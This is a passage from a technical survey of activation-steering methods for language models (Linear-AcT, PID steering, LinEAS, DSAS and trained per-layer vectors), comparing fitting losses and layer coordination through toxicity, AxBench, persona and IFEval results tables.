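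The scale made little difference for toxicity. On prompts likely to provoke toxic text, Linear-AcT cut toxic continuations from 4.17% to 0.56% in Gemma2-2B, and the shift alone cut them to 0.54%. In Llama3-8B, the rate fell from 5.80% to 1.35% with Linear-AcT and to 1.38% with the shift alone. The scale helped more with choosing a strength. To let users apply part of an edit, Rodríguez and colleagues mix the original and mapped activations, $(1-\lambda)a + \lambda(\omega a + \beta)$, so $\lambda = 1$ should give the full effect. When they steered Gemma2-2B toward topics such as football, Linear-AcT peaked near $\lambda = 1$, whereas the shift alone needed about 2.5.

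These fits simplify the problem by treating each neuron independently and using only its average activation over each sentence, although the edit then acts on individual tokens. The averaging seems reasonable. Fitting to the last token instead lowered toxicity in Gemma2-2B from 0.70% to 0.47%, but it also lowered MMLU accuracy from 51.9% to 48.5%. When the aim is to suppress something, the method also leaves unchanged any activation outside the range observed in the source texts, where a map fitted to a few hundred samples is least reliable.

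### Fitting in sequence

Rodríguez and colleagues fit their maps sequentially, a method they call causal estimation. Each layer runs twice, once to supply activations for its fit and once to pass edited activations on, so gathering activations takes about twice as much computation as it does for independent fits.

An appendix to their paper compares the two procedures. A classifier and a language model acting as judge each scored the percentage of toxic continuations:

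| Model and edited layers | Map | Classifier, independent | Classifier, sequential | Judge, independent | Judge, sequential | Perplexity, independent | Perplexity, sequential |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B, attention | Shift | 1.12 ± 0.35 | 1.06 ± 0.17 | 5.60 ± 1.01 | 5.14 ± 0.50 | 13.90 | 14.08 |
| Gemma2-2B, attention | Linear-AcT | 0.97 ± 0.39 | 0.90 ± 0.33 | 5.75 ± 0.90 | 5.06 ± 0.63 | 14.04 | 14.21 |
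| Gemma2-2B, normalization | Shift | 0.62 ± 0.05 | 0.54 ± 0.44 | 4.47 ± 0.65 | 4.10 ± 0.41 | 14.11 | 14.21 |
| Gemma2-2B, normalization | Linear-AcT | 0.65 ± 0.17 | 0.56 ± 0.21 | 4.40 ± 0.39 | 4.14 ± 0.55 | 14.54 | 14.79 |
| Llama3-8B, attention | Shift | 1.40 ± 0.29 | 1.38 ± 0.17 | 6.73 ± 1.13 | 5.60 ± 0.34 | 9.35 | 9.56 |
| Llama3-8B, attention | Linear-AcT | 1.38 ± 0.24 | 1.35 ± 0.39 | 6.55 ± 0.75 | 6.68 ± 0.81 | 9.38 | 9.56 |

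On the classifier's scores, sequential fitting did better in all six comparisons, but by at most 0.09 percentage points, mostly well within the spread between runs. On the judge's scores, it did better in five of six, by up to 1.1 points. *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* reports larger gains for the plain shift, from 1.12% to 0.68% in Gemma2-2B and from 1.78% to 1.21% in Llama3-8B, but almost none for Linear-AcT (0.95% to 1.00%, and 1.87% to 1.68%).

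In all ten comparisons from the two papers, sequential fitting raised perplexity on Wikipedia text, by 0.10 to 0.47. Double counting, in which independent fits correct the same gap repeatedly, would instead suggest higher perplexity for independent fitting, because edits that overshoot should do more damage. The placement of the maps may partly explain the result. In the first paper's Gemma experiments, the maps edit a block's output before it is added to the residual stream. An earlier edit then affects a later map only by changing the later block's output, so the residual connection doesn't deliver the same correction twice.

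The Linear-AcT paper's definition of sequential estimation could also reduce the difference, because it passes both the source and target texts through the edited layers. If the definition is applied literally, a pure shift moves both groups equally and does not close the gap between them, so the next layer corrects it again. The feedback paper steers only the source texts, which avoids this problem and may be why its shift gained more. Neither point explains the rise in perplexity, which would be expected if the sequential edits were slightly stronger.

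### Layers as time steps

Sequential fitting resembles a thermostat: it measures the remaining error, corrects for it and measures again. *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* develops this comparison, treating each layer as a time step. Let $\bar e_k$ be the average gap between target and source activations arriving at layer $k$, and $u_k$ the shift added there. To first order,

$$\bar e_{k+1} = \bar A_k(\bar e_k - u_k) + w_k, \qquad w_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (A_{i,k} - \bar A_k)(e_{i,k} - \bar e_k),$$

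where $A_{i,k}$ is the layer's Jacobian for pair $i$ of source and target texts, $e_{i,k}$ is that pair's own gap, and bars denote averages.

The disturbance $w_k$ arises because texts differ both in their errors and in how strongly the layer responds to those errors. In the earlier toy case, prompt A starts at its target and prompt B starts 2 below. Shifting both up by 1 removes the average error, but leaves A 1 above its target and B 1 below. The next layer multiplies A's error by 1 and B's by 3, so A is still 1 above but B is now 3 below, and the average is 1 below target again.

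Ordinary steering with difference-in-means vectors sets $u_k = K_p \bar e_k$, which engineers call proportional control. If the layers multiply an average error by 0.9 and the disturbance stays at 0.1, the error settles at

$$\frac{0.1}{1 - 0.9\,(1 - K_p)},$$

or about 0.18 for $K_p = 0.5$ and 0.1 for $K_p = 1$. It never reaches zero, because a proportional controller adds nothing once the error is gone, and the next layer then reopens the gap. This leftover is the steady-state error.

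The paper's method, PID steering, adds two terms:

$$u_k = K_p \bar e_k + K_i \sum_{j<k} \bar e_j + K_d(\bar e_k - \bar e_{k-1}).$$

The integral term, with gain $K_i$, accumulates past errors. When the current error reaches zero, the accumulated sum still supplies a shift, which settles at $0.1/0.9 \approx 0.11$ in the example. The edit therefore pushes activations slightly past their target at one layer so that they arrive on target at the next. A joint fit might produce the same shift by accounting for later layers, but the integral term bases it on errors at earlier layers, so it works only as long as the coming disturbance resembles the past one. It can also build up too much correction and overshoot. The derivative term, with gain $K_d$, counteracts this by responding to how fast the error changes.

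The stability proof for proportional control requires $K_p$ to lie within $1/M$ of 1, where $M$ is an upper bound on how much the average Jacobian can stretch an error. If $M$ is 10, $K_p$ must lie between 0.9 and 1.1. The integral term can cancel only the part of the disturbance that a shift at the previous layer can reach.

In a randomly initialized 150-layer model and in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the measured error followed the predicted pattern. It leveled off above zero under proportional control, reached zero but with a large overshoot when the integral term was added, and overshot less when the derivative term was added too. Toxicity fell from 0.68% with the sequential shift to 0.51% with PID steering in Gemma2-2B (spread 0.21 for both), and from 1.21% to 0.72% in Llama3-8B (spreads 0.41 and 0.49). The judge's toxicity scores also fell, from 3.23% to 2.90% in Gemma2-2B and from 5.09% to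 4.36% in Llama3-8B. Some of the improvement may come from tuning, because PID steering has three gains to set.

### One loss for all the maps

LinEAS (linear end-to-end activation steering) uses the same kind of map as Linear-AcT but trains all the layers' maps together by gradient descent. Rodríguez and colleagues first run the target texts through the unedited network and store the activations. They then insert a map $T_\ell(z) = \omega_\ell \odot z + b_\ell$ after each chosen layer, where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry, and run the source texts through the edited network.

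At each layer, the loss compares the two sets of activations one neuron at a time. It sorts the values, as Linear-AcT does, and averages the squared differences between matched values. This is the squared one-dimensional Wasserstein distance, a measure of how far one set of numbers has to move to become the other. The full loss adds up the distances over neurons and layers:

$$\mathcal C = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \Delta_\ell, \qquad \Delta_\ell = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{d_\ell} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left(\xi_{\ell,j}^{(i)} - \eta_{\ell,j}^{(i)}\right)^2.$$

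Here $\xi_{\ell,j}^{(i)}$ is the $i$-th smallest value of neuron $j$ on the source texts in the edited network, $\eta_{\ell,j}^{(i)}$ is the neuron's $i$-th smallest value on the target texts in the unedited network, and $d_\ell$ is the number of neurons.

Backpropagation then passes gradients through all the maps and the frozen layers between them. For the shift at layer $\ell$,

$$\nabla_{b_\ell}\mathcal C = \sum_{m=\ell}^{L}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left(J^{\,i}_{m\leftarrow \ell}\right)^{\top}\frac{\partial \Delta_m}{\partial \xi_m^{\,i}},$$

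where $J^{\,i}_{m\leftarrow \ell}$ is the Jacobian from the edited activation at layer $\ell$ to the one at layer $m$ for text $i$, including the maps in between. A local fit uses only the $m = \ell$ term. The other terms let LinEAS accept a worse match at one layer if this improves later ones, as the joint fit on both layers' errors did for prompts A and B.

The loss doesn't measure the model's output, so despite its name it is not end-to-end in the sense used here. It also can't detect mismatched combinations of neuron values. If target texts always set two neurons to (0, 0) or (1, 1) and edited source texts always set them to (0, 1) or (1, 0), each neuron can still have the right distribution by itself, which makes the loss zero.

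Training all the maps together also makes it possible to ask which edits the network needs. A sparse group penalty adds

$$\gamma \sum_\ell \Big[\lambda_1\big(\|\omega_\ell - 1\|_1 + \|b_\ell\|_1\big) + \lambda_G\sqrt{d_\ell}\,\big(\|\omega_\ell - 1\|_2 + \|b_\ell\|_2\big)\Big],$$

which is zero when every map leaves its input unchanged. After each gradient step, the first part moves every shift, and every scale's distance from 1, toward zero by a fixed amount and stops there. With an amount of 0.1, a shift of 0.3 becomes 0.2 and a shift of 0.05 disappears. The second part treats a layer's shifts as one vector and its scales as another, so it can switch off a whole layer. Separate local fits could discard small edits too, but they couldn't find out whether another layer's map would make up for the loss.

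### The toxicity experiment

Rodríguez and colleagues fitted LinEAS to 32 toxic and 32 non-toxic sentences for 1,000 steps, without the sparsity penalty. They tested it on 1,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts (RTP) and on the 2,546 prompts of Thoroughly Engineered Toxicity (TET), a harder set. The baselines included a prompt asking for a non-toxic continuation, CAA at the middle layer or at all layers, and ReFT, which trains small edits to the model's representations. The strongest used reinforcement learning (RL) to train an adapter, with the classifier that scores the test as its reward. The results below come from the preprint of the paper, which appeared at the NeurIPS 2025 conference as *LinEAS*:

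| Model | Method | Toxic on RTP (%) | Toxic on TET (%) | Perplexity | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5B | None | 3.00 ± 0.54 | 23.09 ± 0.67 | 13.67 | 60.95 |
| | RL with the test classifier | 1.07 ± 0.40 | 7.94 ± 0.01 | 13.70 | 60.78 |
| | Prompt | 4.07 ± 0.38 | 21.02 ± 1.44 | 13.65 | 60.96 |
| | CAA, middle layer | 2.86 ± 0.53 | 23.33 ± 1.25 | 13.69 | 60.47 |
| | CAA, all layers | 1.15 ± 0.37 | 5.77 ± 2.14 | 19.30 | 37.67 |
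| | ReFT | 2.57 ± 0.60 | 18.17 ± 3.04 | 15.58 | 58.84 |
| | ITI | 1.87 ± 0.21 | 18.16 ± 0.62 | 12.39 | 60.88 |
| | Linear-AcT | 1.50 ± 0.35 | 13.88 ± 1.72 | 13.88 | 60.09 |
| | LinEAS | 1.07 ± 0.46 | 12.70 ± 0.74 | 14.10 | 59.97 |
| Gemma2-2B | None | 4.00 ± 0.45 | 13.39 ± 1.42 | 14.79 | 53.03 |
| | RL with the test classifier | 0.83 ± 0.25 | 3.47 ± 0.01 | 15.38 | 52.56 |
| | Prompt | 4.60 ± 0.36 | 12.32 ± 0.67 | 14.81 | 53.18 |
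| | CAA, middle layer | 4.93 ± 0.42 | 14.04 ± 0.52 | 14.88 | 51.49 |
| | CAA, all layers | 0.80 ± 0.00 | 2.44 ± 1.99 | 23.52 | 26.86 |
| | ReFT | 2.85 ± 0.49 | 11.15 ± 1.91 | 19.93 | 48.99 |
| | ITI | 1.17 ± 0.60 | 7.15 ± 0.92 | 14.00 | 52.78 |
| | Linear-AcT | 1.60 ± 0.32 | 7.76 ± 0.39 | 14.78 | 52.43 |
| | LinEAS | 0.73 ± 0.10 | 4.02 ± 0.68 | 15.46 | 52.22 |
| DeepSeek-7B | None | 4.30 ± 0.70 | 18.62 ± 0.51 | 8.49 | 48.31 |
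| | RL with the test classifier | 1.97 ± 0.38 | 5.07 ± 0.00 | 8.67 | 47.76 |
| | Prompt | 4.20 ± 0.70 | 15.69 ± 0.82 | 8.51 | 48.23 |
| | CAA, middle layer | 4.72 ± 0.54 | 19.07 ± 0.98 | 8.73 | 44.76 |
| | CAA, all layers | 0.07 ± 0.15 | 0.33 ± 0.65 | > 1000 | 23.14 |
| | ReFT | 2.25 ± 1.04 | 10.39 ± 6.01 | 51.58 | 35.56 |
| | ITI | 2.83 ± 0.40 | 15.18 ± 2.00 | 7.71 | 48.47 |
| | Linear-AcT | 2.23 ± 0.69 | 11.08 ± 0.76 | 8.67 | 47.71 |
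| | LinEAS | 2.30 ± 0.14 | 12.09 ± 0.83 | 8.38 | 48.13 |
| Qwen-7B | None | 3.92 ± 0.59 | 25.16 ± 0.92 | 10.67 | 74.26 |
| | RL with the test classifier | 1.30 ± 0.44 | 6.59 ± 0.01 | 10.68 | 74.08 |
| | Prompt | 6.80 ± 0.00 | 21.22 ± 0.21 | 10.65 | 74.23 |
| | CAA, middle layer | 4.00 ± 0.45 | 22.32 ± 1.13 | 10.66 | 73.45 |
| | CAA, all layers | 1.20 ± 0.00 | 9.25 ± 3.07 | 12.83 | 48.58 |
| | ReFT | 3.33 ± 0.96 | 20.38 ± 2.37 | 13.80 | 70.43 |
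| | ITI | 2.97 ± 0.21 | 20.68 ± 2.21 | 9.56 | 74.20 |
| | Linear-AcT | 2.25 ± 0.13 | 16.04 ± 0.95 | 10.77 | 73.56 |
| | LinEAS | 1.88 ± 0.19 | 15.39 ± 0.60 | 10.83 | 73.56 |

LinEAS reduced toxicity in every model, with slightly worse perplexity and MMLU accuracy. It reduced toxicity clearly more than Linear-AcT on Gemma2-2B and slightly more on the two Qwen models. On DeepSeek-7B, the two methods performed about equally on RTP, and Linear-AcT was slightly better on TET. The RL baseline did much better than either on TET in three of the four models, though it had the advantage of training on the test's own classifier.

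The CAA results look like double counting. Applying the mean-difference shift at the middle layer alone barely changed anything, but applying it at every layer brought two of the models down to near-guessing on MMLU. CAA edits the residual stream, so its shifts can add up across layers. However, the experiment also used CAA at full strength without tuning, so we can't tell how much of the damage came from repeated correction and how much from shifts that were too large.

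### Layer types and sample sizes

In the main comparison, each method edits the type of layer where it worked best, which was a set of normalization layers for LinEAS and the attention outputs for ITI and Linear-AcT. Gemma2-2B has twice as many of these normalization layers as attention outputs, so LinEAS has twice as many parameters as Linear-AcT on that model (0.24 million against 0.12 million).

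Rodríguez and colleagues also compared the methods on the same layer types. At the normalization layers, LinEAS did much better than Linear-AcT. In DeepSeek-7B, Linear-AcT raised toxicity on RTP from 4.30% to 5.62%, while LinEAS cut it to 2.30%. In Gemma2-2B, toxicity was 0.73% with LinEAS and 1.35% with Linear-AcT, so the extra parameters can't account for LinEAS's whole lead.

At the attention outputs, the joint fit had much less of an advantage. LinEAS had higher RTP toxicity than Linear-AcT on Gemma2-2B (2.10% against 1.60%) and similar RTP toxicity on the other three models. It reduced TET toxicity on those three by 1.9 to 2.6 points more than Linear-AcT, but in Qwen-7B it also led to lower MMLU accuracy (71.3% against 73.6%) and higher perplexity (12.5 against 10.8). Joint fitting seems to make the choice of layer less critical, but it adds less where a local method already works well.

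More data also narrowed the gap. With 1,024 sentences per set, Linear-AcT had lower TET toxicity than LinEAS in three of the four models, by 0.1 to 1.0 points. (The caption's claim that LinEAS has a large lead on TET doesn't match these numbers.) On Gemma2-2B, LinEAS still had lower toxicity than Linear-AcT (3.46% against 6.08%), but ITI had lower toxicity than both (2.68%). The local methods may therefore have done worse at 32 sentences partly because their estimates were noisy, which more data can fix without coordination between layers.

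With 32 sentences, fitting took 4 seconds for ITI, 16 for Linear-AcT, 564 for LinEAS and 5,940 for the RL baseline. LinEAS and Linear-AcT use the same kind of map, so their edits take the same amount of compute to run. If a map has a fixed strength and directly follows a linear layer, it can be merged into that layer's weights and adds no compute.

### Sparser edits, combined concepts and images

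Most of the maps in a LinEAS edit are unnecessary. In Qwen-7B, the penalty could cut the share of edited neurons from nearly all to about 1% with little change in toxicity, while perplexity and MMLU accuracy improved. After 100 training steps the edit was too weak, and after 10,000 the model's general performance suffered, which Rodríguez and colleagues attribute to overfitting.

They also combined edits that had been trained separately. For each of five concepts (day, night, elephant, football and fishing), they fitted one edit to Gemma2-2B from 50 sentences, then applied two edits at once and had the model continue "Once upon a time." A single Linear-AcT edit produced its concept 82% of the time, compared with 73% for LinEAS. With two edits active, a given concept appeared 17% of the time under Linear-AcT and about 52% under LinEAS. Both concepts appeared together in 1.3% of the texts under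 Linear-AcT and 19% under LinEAS, compared with 17% when the prompt asked for both.

The sparsity penalty contributed only a little to this, since LinEAS without it still reached 16%. One difficulty with any such pair is that the second map also rescales the first map's shift, so a scale of 0.5 would halve that shift. The LinEAS maps evidently interfere with each other less, even though their joint training covers only the layers within one edit and does not include the other concept.

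The image experiments used DMD2, a model that generates a picture from text in a single step. LinEAS and Linear-AcT learned styles such as anime, cyberpunk and watercolor from 32 prompts per set. They scored almost the same on an automatic measure of how well the pictures matched the style, at 0.30 and 0.29, and preserved the original content about equally well. The difference was larger when ten participants made 1,000 choices between LinEAS, Linear-AcT and ITI. Asked which picture best combined the prompt and style while staying faithful to the original, they chose LinEAS 63% of the time.

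### A separate strength for each token

All of these maps act on every input, including text that needs no correction. Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, add a gate to each edited layer. The method, DSAS, replaces an activation $t$ with

$$(1 - h_\ell(t))\,t + h_\ell(t)\,T_\ell(t), \qquad h_\ell(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_\ell^{\top} t + c_\ell)}},$$

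so a gate near 0 leaves the token alone and a gate near 1 applies the full edit. In the basic version, the gate is a classifier that learns to separate source texts from neutral control texts. Each layer's gate is an independent fit to the unedited network, and it works with any existing steering map.

The jointly trained version learns the gates and the LinEAS maps together. The LinEAS loss alone does not penalize open gates, so they drift toward 1 everywhere. To prevent this, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues add a control loss, the squared distance between each control text's activations before and after editing, summed over layers. This loss requires no sorting because each control text's edited activations are compared with its own activations in the unedited network.

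They fitted everything at the attention outputs from 32 toxic, 32 non-toxic and 32 control sentences. For each method, they then chose the strength with the lowest TET toxicity that raised perplexity by at most 5% and lowered MMLU accuracy by at most 3%:

| Method | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.50 | 18.53 | 29.39 |
| CAA | 13.67 | 4.51 | 14.19 |
| CAA with separately fitted gate | 8.64 | 3.48 | 9.79 |
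| ITI | 16.50 | 6.97 | 18.76 |
| ITI with separately fitted gate | 11.79 | 3.17 | 13.84 |
| LinEAS | 9.78 | 6.50 | 15.57 |
| LinEAS with separately fitted gate | 3.98 | 2.26 | 12.80 |
| LinEAS with joint gate, ReLU | 5.18 | 1.64 | 12.89 |
| LinEAS with joint gate, sigmoid | 6.11 | 0.91 | 14.83 |

The gate, which uses a ReLU or sigmoid to turn a score into a steering strength, helped every method on every model, but training it jointly beat fitting it separately only on Gemma 2. The joint version also drops the classifier's labels and the step that reduces its inputs to five dimensions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of coordinating the layers. Separately fitted gates still respond to earlier edits to some extent, even though they weren't fitted on edited activations. If those edits have already moved a token away from the source region, later gates steer it less, which limits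 double counting.

CAA, a simple difference in means, does far better here than in the LinEAS experiment. With a tuned strength and edits at the attention outputs, it beat ungated LinEAS on two of the three models. With a separately fitted gate, it had the lowest toxicity on Qwen 2.5 7B.

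## Does the gain in steering come from the loss or from coordinating layers?

LinEAS differs from Linear-AcT in that its loss includes errors at later layers and it trains the maps at all layers together. Either difference could explain LinEAS's lower toxicity. Heyman and Vandeputte come closest to separating the two effects, because they tested several kinds of edit with several losses on the same models.

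### Edits that imitate a prompt

An instruction to flatter the user changes a model's activations, so a prompt is a kind of steering. To measure the change, Heyman and Vandeputte run the same response through the model with and without the instruction and subtract the activations. In Llama-3.2-3B, the difference is close to zero at many tokens but large at others, such as the ends of sentences and points where a flattering answer could diverge from a neutral one.

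The usual steering edit ignores this variation and adds the same vector $\alpha z$ at every token. Heyman and Vandeputte compare this constant edit with a token-specific one, which they call prompt steering replacement:

$$h \;\to\; h + \alpha\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w^{\top}h + b)\,z.$$

Training determines the values of $w$, $b$ and $z$. The ReLU function replaces negative scores with zero, so the edit can skip tokens where the prompt would have no effect. Both edits have a one-layer form and an all-layer form. In the all-layer form, each layer has its own parameters, and a single loss trains them all.

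They fit the constant one-layer edit with three objectives. Difference in means is the familiar local method. Output likelihood trains the edit to make a response that shows the desired trait more probable, which is end-to-end. Squared error is the prompt-imitation loss introduced earlier, summed from the edited layer $\ell$ onward:

$$\sum_{m \ge \ell} \sum_i \left\| h^{\text{edited}}_{m,i} - h^{\text{prompted}}_{m,i} \right\|^2,$$

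where $i$ runs over tokens. If this sum stopped at layer $\ell$, the best constant vector at strength 1 would be the average of prompted minus unprompted activations, which is itself a difference in means.

### The same edit with a different loss

*AxBench* (2025) is a benchmark that measures how well a model works a given concept into its answers. Heyman and Vandeputte used 500 concepts for each of two Gemma models, with 72 training examples per concept. A judge model gives each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for fluency, relevance to the question and presence of the concept. The score is their harmonic mean, so an answer that is full of the concept but ignores the question scores close to zero.

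The edit in every row below is one constant vector at layer 20, so only the fitting differs:

| Objective | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.178 | 0.322 |
| Output likelihood | 0.504 | 0.633 |
| Squared error at layer 20 and later | 0.311 | 0.903 |
| Preference loss (RePS) | 0.606 | 0.892 |

The last row comes from *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (2025). Its loss, RePS, trains the vector so that adding it favors the steered response over the ordinary one and reversing the edit removes the concept.

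Coordination between layers can't explain any of these differences, because only one layer is edited. On the 9B model, the best downstream objective scores nearly three times as high as the difference in means. Heyman and Vandeputte took the difference-in-means scores from *AxBench* rather than rerunning the method, but the two setups seem comparable. ReFT-r1, an *AxBench* method that also trains a one-layer vector on output likelihood, scored 0.509 and 0.630, almost the same as Heyman and Vandeputte's likelihood-trained vector. ReFT-r1 was also the only steering method in *AxBench* that scored close to prompting or fine-tuning.

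Likelihood beat squared error on the 2B model but lost to it on the 9B model, so measuring the loss closer to the output isn't always better. On the 2B model, the squared-error vector mostly seems too weak. Its answers scored 1.78 for relevance but only 0.35 for the concept, compared with 1.63 and 0.59 for the likelihood vector. One possible reason is that squared error imitates the model's own response to a prompt, and the 2B model doesn't respond to prompts very well (prompting scored 0.731, against 1.075 on the 9B model). The likelihood loss instead used a stronger model's responses as targets.

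For mathematical reasoning, Sinii and colleagues found that a single vector trained with an end-to-end loss recovered a substantial fraction of the gain from full fine-tuning, and that this worked at many different layers.

### From one layer to all layers

Heyman and Vandeputte's all-layer edits scored higher than their one-layer counterparts in every AxBench comparison. For constant vectors, the total improvement over the difference in means splits into two steps:

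| Model and trained objective | Gain from changing the loss, one layer | Further gain from editing all layers jointly |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, likelihood | 0.326 | 0.288 |
| Gemma-2-2B, squared error | 0.133 | 0.472 |
| Gemma-2-9B, likelihood | 0.311 | 0.124 |
| Gemma-2-9B, squared error | 0.581 | 0.150 |

Most of the improvement on the larger model comes from the loss, but on the smaller model the main source depends on which loss is used. The likelihood rows give the cleaner comparison because, with squared error, moving to all layers also changes the loss by adding the layers before layer 20.

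The token-specific edit trained on squared error at all layers scored highest, at 0.871 and 1.120, and beat prompting on both models. On the 2B model, however, its relevance was 1.43, compared with 1.76 for prompting.

The persona tests steered three models toward evil, sycophantic and hallucinating answers. A judge scored how strongly each answer showed the trait, and another scored its coherence out of 100. Stronger steering usually raises the first and lowers the second, so Heyman and Vandeputte searched for the strength that gave a fixed coherence. They used a coherence of 80 and the coherence that prompting achieves. Each cell gives the trait score at 80, then at the prompt's coherence:

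| Edit and objective | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, constant, difference in means | 46.1 / 28.9 | 49.8 / 30.2 | 74.8 / 34.8 |
| One layer, constant, likelihood | 72.5 / 42.9 | 88.4 / 44.0 | 69.5 / 51.8 |
| One layer, constant, squared error | 79.3 / 57.4 | 89.0 / 50.1 | 71.6 / 48.8 |
| One layer, token-specific, likelihood | 89.6 / 52.6 | 96.8 / 45.0 | 83.3 / 59.1 |
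| One layer, token-specific, squared error | 91.1 / 66.8 | 98.8 / 74.7 | 83.3 / 60.9 |
| All layers, constant, likelihood | 98.2 / 85.6 | 98.8 / 85.9 | 96.1 / 73.6 |
| All layers, constant, squared error | 98.9 / 95.8 | 98.9 / 91.3 | 96.1 / 83.6 |
| All layers, token-specific, likelihood | 97.5 / 94.4 | 98.4 / 82.3 | 95.3 / 65.7 |
| All layers, token-specific, squared error | 98.6 / 92.5 | 99.2 / 96.4 | 96.8 / 83.9 |
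| Prompt | – / 91.5 | – / 95.7 | – / 71.6 |

Qwen2.5-7B is an exception to the pattern from AxBench. At a coherence of 80, the difference in means (74.8) beat the vectors trained with likelihood (69.5) and squared error (71.6). The difference in means acts only on response tokens, while the trained vectors also act on the question. Restricting the trained vectors to the response didn't change the order (70.9 and 73.5). At the prompt's coherence, which is stricter for these edits, the order reverses and the difference in means is far behind.

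Here, editing more layers improved steering more than changing the loss did. With coherence matched to the prompt's, switching a one-layer constant edit from difference in means to likelihood added 14 to 17 points, and extending it to all layers added another 22 to 43. Constant and token-specific edits to all layers performed about equally well when trained on squared error.

IFEval tests whether answers follow formatting instructions, such as avoiding commas or writing in JSON. A program checks the answers, and Heyman and Vandeputte fixed the strength at 1. The figures are percentages of instructions followed when the prompt doesn't contain them, except in the last row:

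| Edit and objective | Phi-3-mini | Gemma-2-2B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 11.9 | 10.6 | 6.8 | 11.4 |
| One layer, constant, likelihood | 11.6 | 10.7 | 19.0 | 13.4 |
| One layer, constant, squared error | 12.4 | 10.6 | 8.7 | 12.8 |
| One layer, token-specific, likelihood | 62.8 | 54.9 | 62.7 | 66.1 |
| One layer, token-specific, squared error | 29.3 | 39.0 | 22.3 | 47.5 |
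| All layers, constant, likelihood | 61.9 | 36.9 | 69.2 | 50.4 |
| All layers, constant, squared error | 13.4 | 18.4 | 37.0 | 19.0 |
| All layers, token-specific, likelihood | 69.0 | 68.7 | 61.1 | 71.9 |
| All layers, token-specific, squared error | 48.8 | 61.2 | 54.1 | 71.3 |
| Prompt | 72.5 | 66.8 | 61.8 | 85.7 |

A better loss is not enough here. On Phi-3-mini and Gemma-2-2B, the one-layer constant vector trained on likelihood did about as well as no steering. An older method that combines a difference-in-means vector with a strength adjusted at each token did better on all four models, at 20% to 39%, even though its vector was not trained on an output loss.

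Making the edit token-specific helped about as much as adding layers. Under the likelihood loss, editing all layers instead of one raised the constant edit's score by 26 to 50 points. It raised the token-specific edit's score by at most 14 points, and lowered it slightly on Mistral-7B. Much of the constant edit's gain from extra layers may therefore have come from added flexibility, since later blocks make the effect of a constant shift vary between tokens.

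### Why joint training finds different vectors

Heyman and Vandeputte also compared the directions of their vectors for sycophancy in Llama-3.2-3B. One-layer vectors resembled each other more than jointly trained all-layer vectors did, even across different losses. The all-layer vectors were nearly perpendicular to the one-layer vectors at the same layer. They also differed from each other, even at layers where two all-layer edits produced almost the same activations.

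A vector trained at one layer has to produce the entire effect, while jointly trained vectors can share it, with gradients from later layers shaping each one. A jointly trained vector may therefore make little sense on its own, as in the restricted-edit example, where the best first shift was in the wrong direction.

Layers can also share an effect in many ways. If the second of two successive layers passes the first layer's shift on unchanged, shifts of 1 and 0 add up to the same total as shifts of 3 and −2. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) trained one vector per layer jointly for ten traits in 18 models, using several random seeds. In one model, the solutions from different seeds had a cosine similarity of only 0.13. Yet on a straight line between two solutions, the weakest point tested usually kept all of the effect (a median of 100%).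 Low similarity between two sets of vectors is therefore weak evidence that one set does something the other can't.

### How later layers change a one-layer edit

Heyman and Vandeputte measured how closely each edit copies the prompt by dividing the distance between the edited and prompted activations by the size of the prompt's own change to the activations. An unedited model scores exactly 1. The one-layer edits scored above 1 at the layer they edited, so they left the activations further from the prompted ones than no edit would have. In later layers the score fell below 1. Heyman and Vandeputte infer that the model partly undoes an unfaithful edit and returns to more ordinary behavior, which agrees with the error correction that Finlayson and colleagues found.

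The ratio could also fall without any correction. Suppose an edit shifts an activation by 2.5 where the prompt would shift it by 1, for a relative error of 1.5. If the edit stays in the residual stream unchanged while the prompt's shift grows to 2, the relative error drops to 0.25. The prompt's effect does grow with depth in these models, so this probably explains some of the fall.

The paper's token-by-token examples are more direct evidence. A constant edit at layer 16 is equally strong at every token by construction, but by layer 26 its effect varied between tokens in a pattern that had begun to resemble the prompt's. Later layers had reshaped the edit, although the paper shows this for only two responses.

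The all-layer token-specific edit trained on squared error was the most faithful. From about layer 10 of Llama-3.2-3B onward, it matched the activations from one sycophancy prompt more closely than a differently worded sycophancy prompt did.

### The missing comparison

Moving from a one-layer edit to a jointly trained all-layer edit both adds edited layers and coordinates them. A proper control would fit each layer's vector independently with the same loss and data, then apply all the vectors together and retune a common strength. Heyman and Vandeputte don't report this control in the main paper or the appendices. They compare the directions of difference-in-means vectors and jointly trained vectors at each layer, but none of their tables includes results from applying separately fitted vectors at all layers.

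Without the control, we can't attribute the further gains on AxBench to coordination. Coordination could contribute even more than the 0.288 gain on Gemma-2-2B, because a stack of separately trained vectors might double-count the effect and score below a single vector. If the stack instead scored close to 0.792, coordination would contribute almost nothing.

Gröger and colleagues ran the closest available comparison. On AxBench with Gemma-2-2B, their jointly trained vectors scored 0.87, while CAA vectors added at the same places in the model scored 0.21. The CAA score is barely above the 0.178 that another study reported for a difference in means at one layer. This suggests that extra layers do little for a purely local fit, although the two studies' setups may differ. Gröger and colleagues found a similar gap on nine other behaviors in 18 models, where the trained vectors produced the behavior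 at a rate of 0.68 and the best of three extracted vectors at 0.17. But the trained vectors use a different loss and are also fitted jointly, so these results don't separate the two effects either.

*Predicting Steering Vectors and Adapter Weights for Few-Shot Author-Style Transfer* (2026) has the same limitation. Manually constructed vectors at all 36 layers reached a style accuracy of 2.5, compared with 35.0 for learned vectors, though on different sets of texts. At the three middle layers compared, the two kinds of vector had similar lengths but were nearly perpendicular, so a difference in strength is unlikely to be the main reason for the gap. Steering at more layers doesn't always help, either. In *First-Order Steering* (2026), which converts trained weight changes into steering vectors, the benefit of steering at all layers depended on the model.

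### Choosing one direction by its effect on the output

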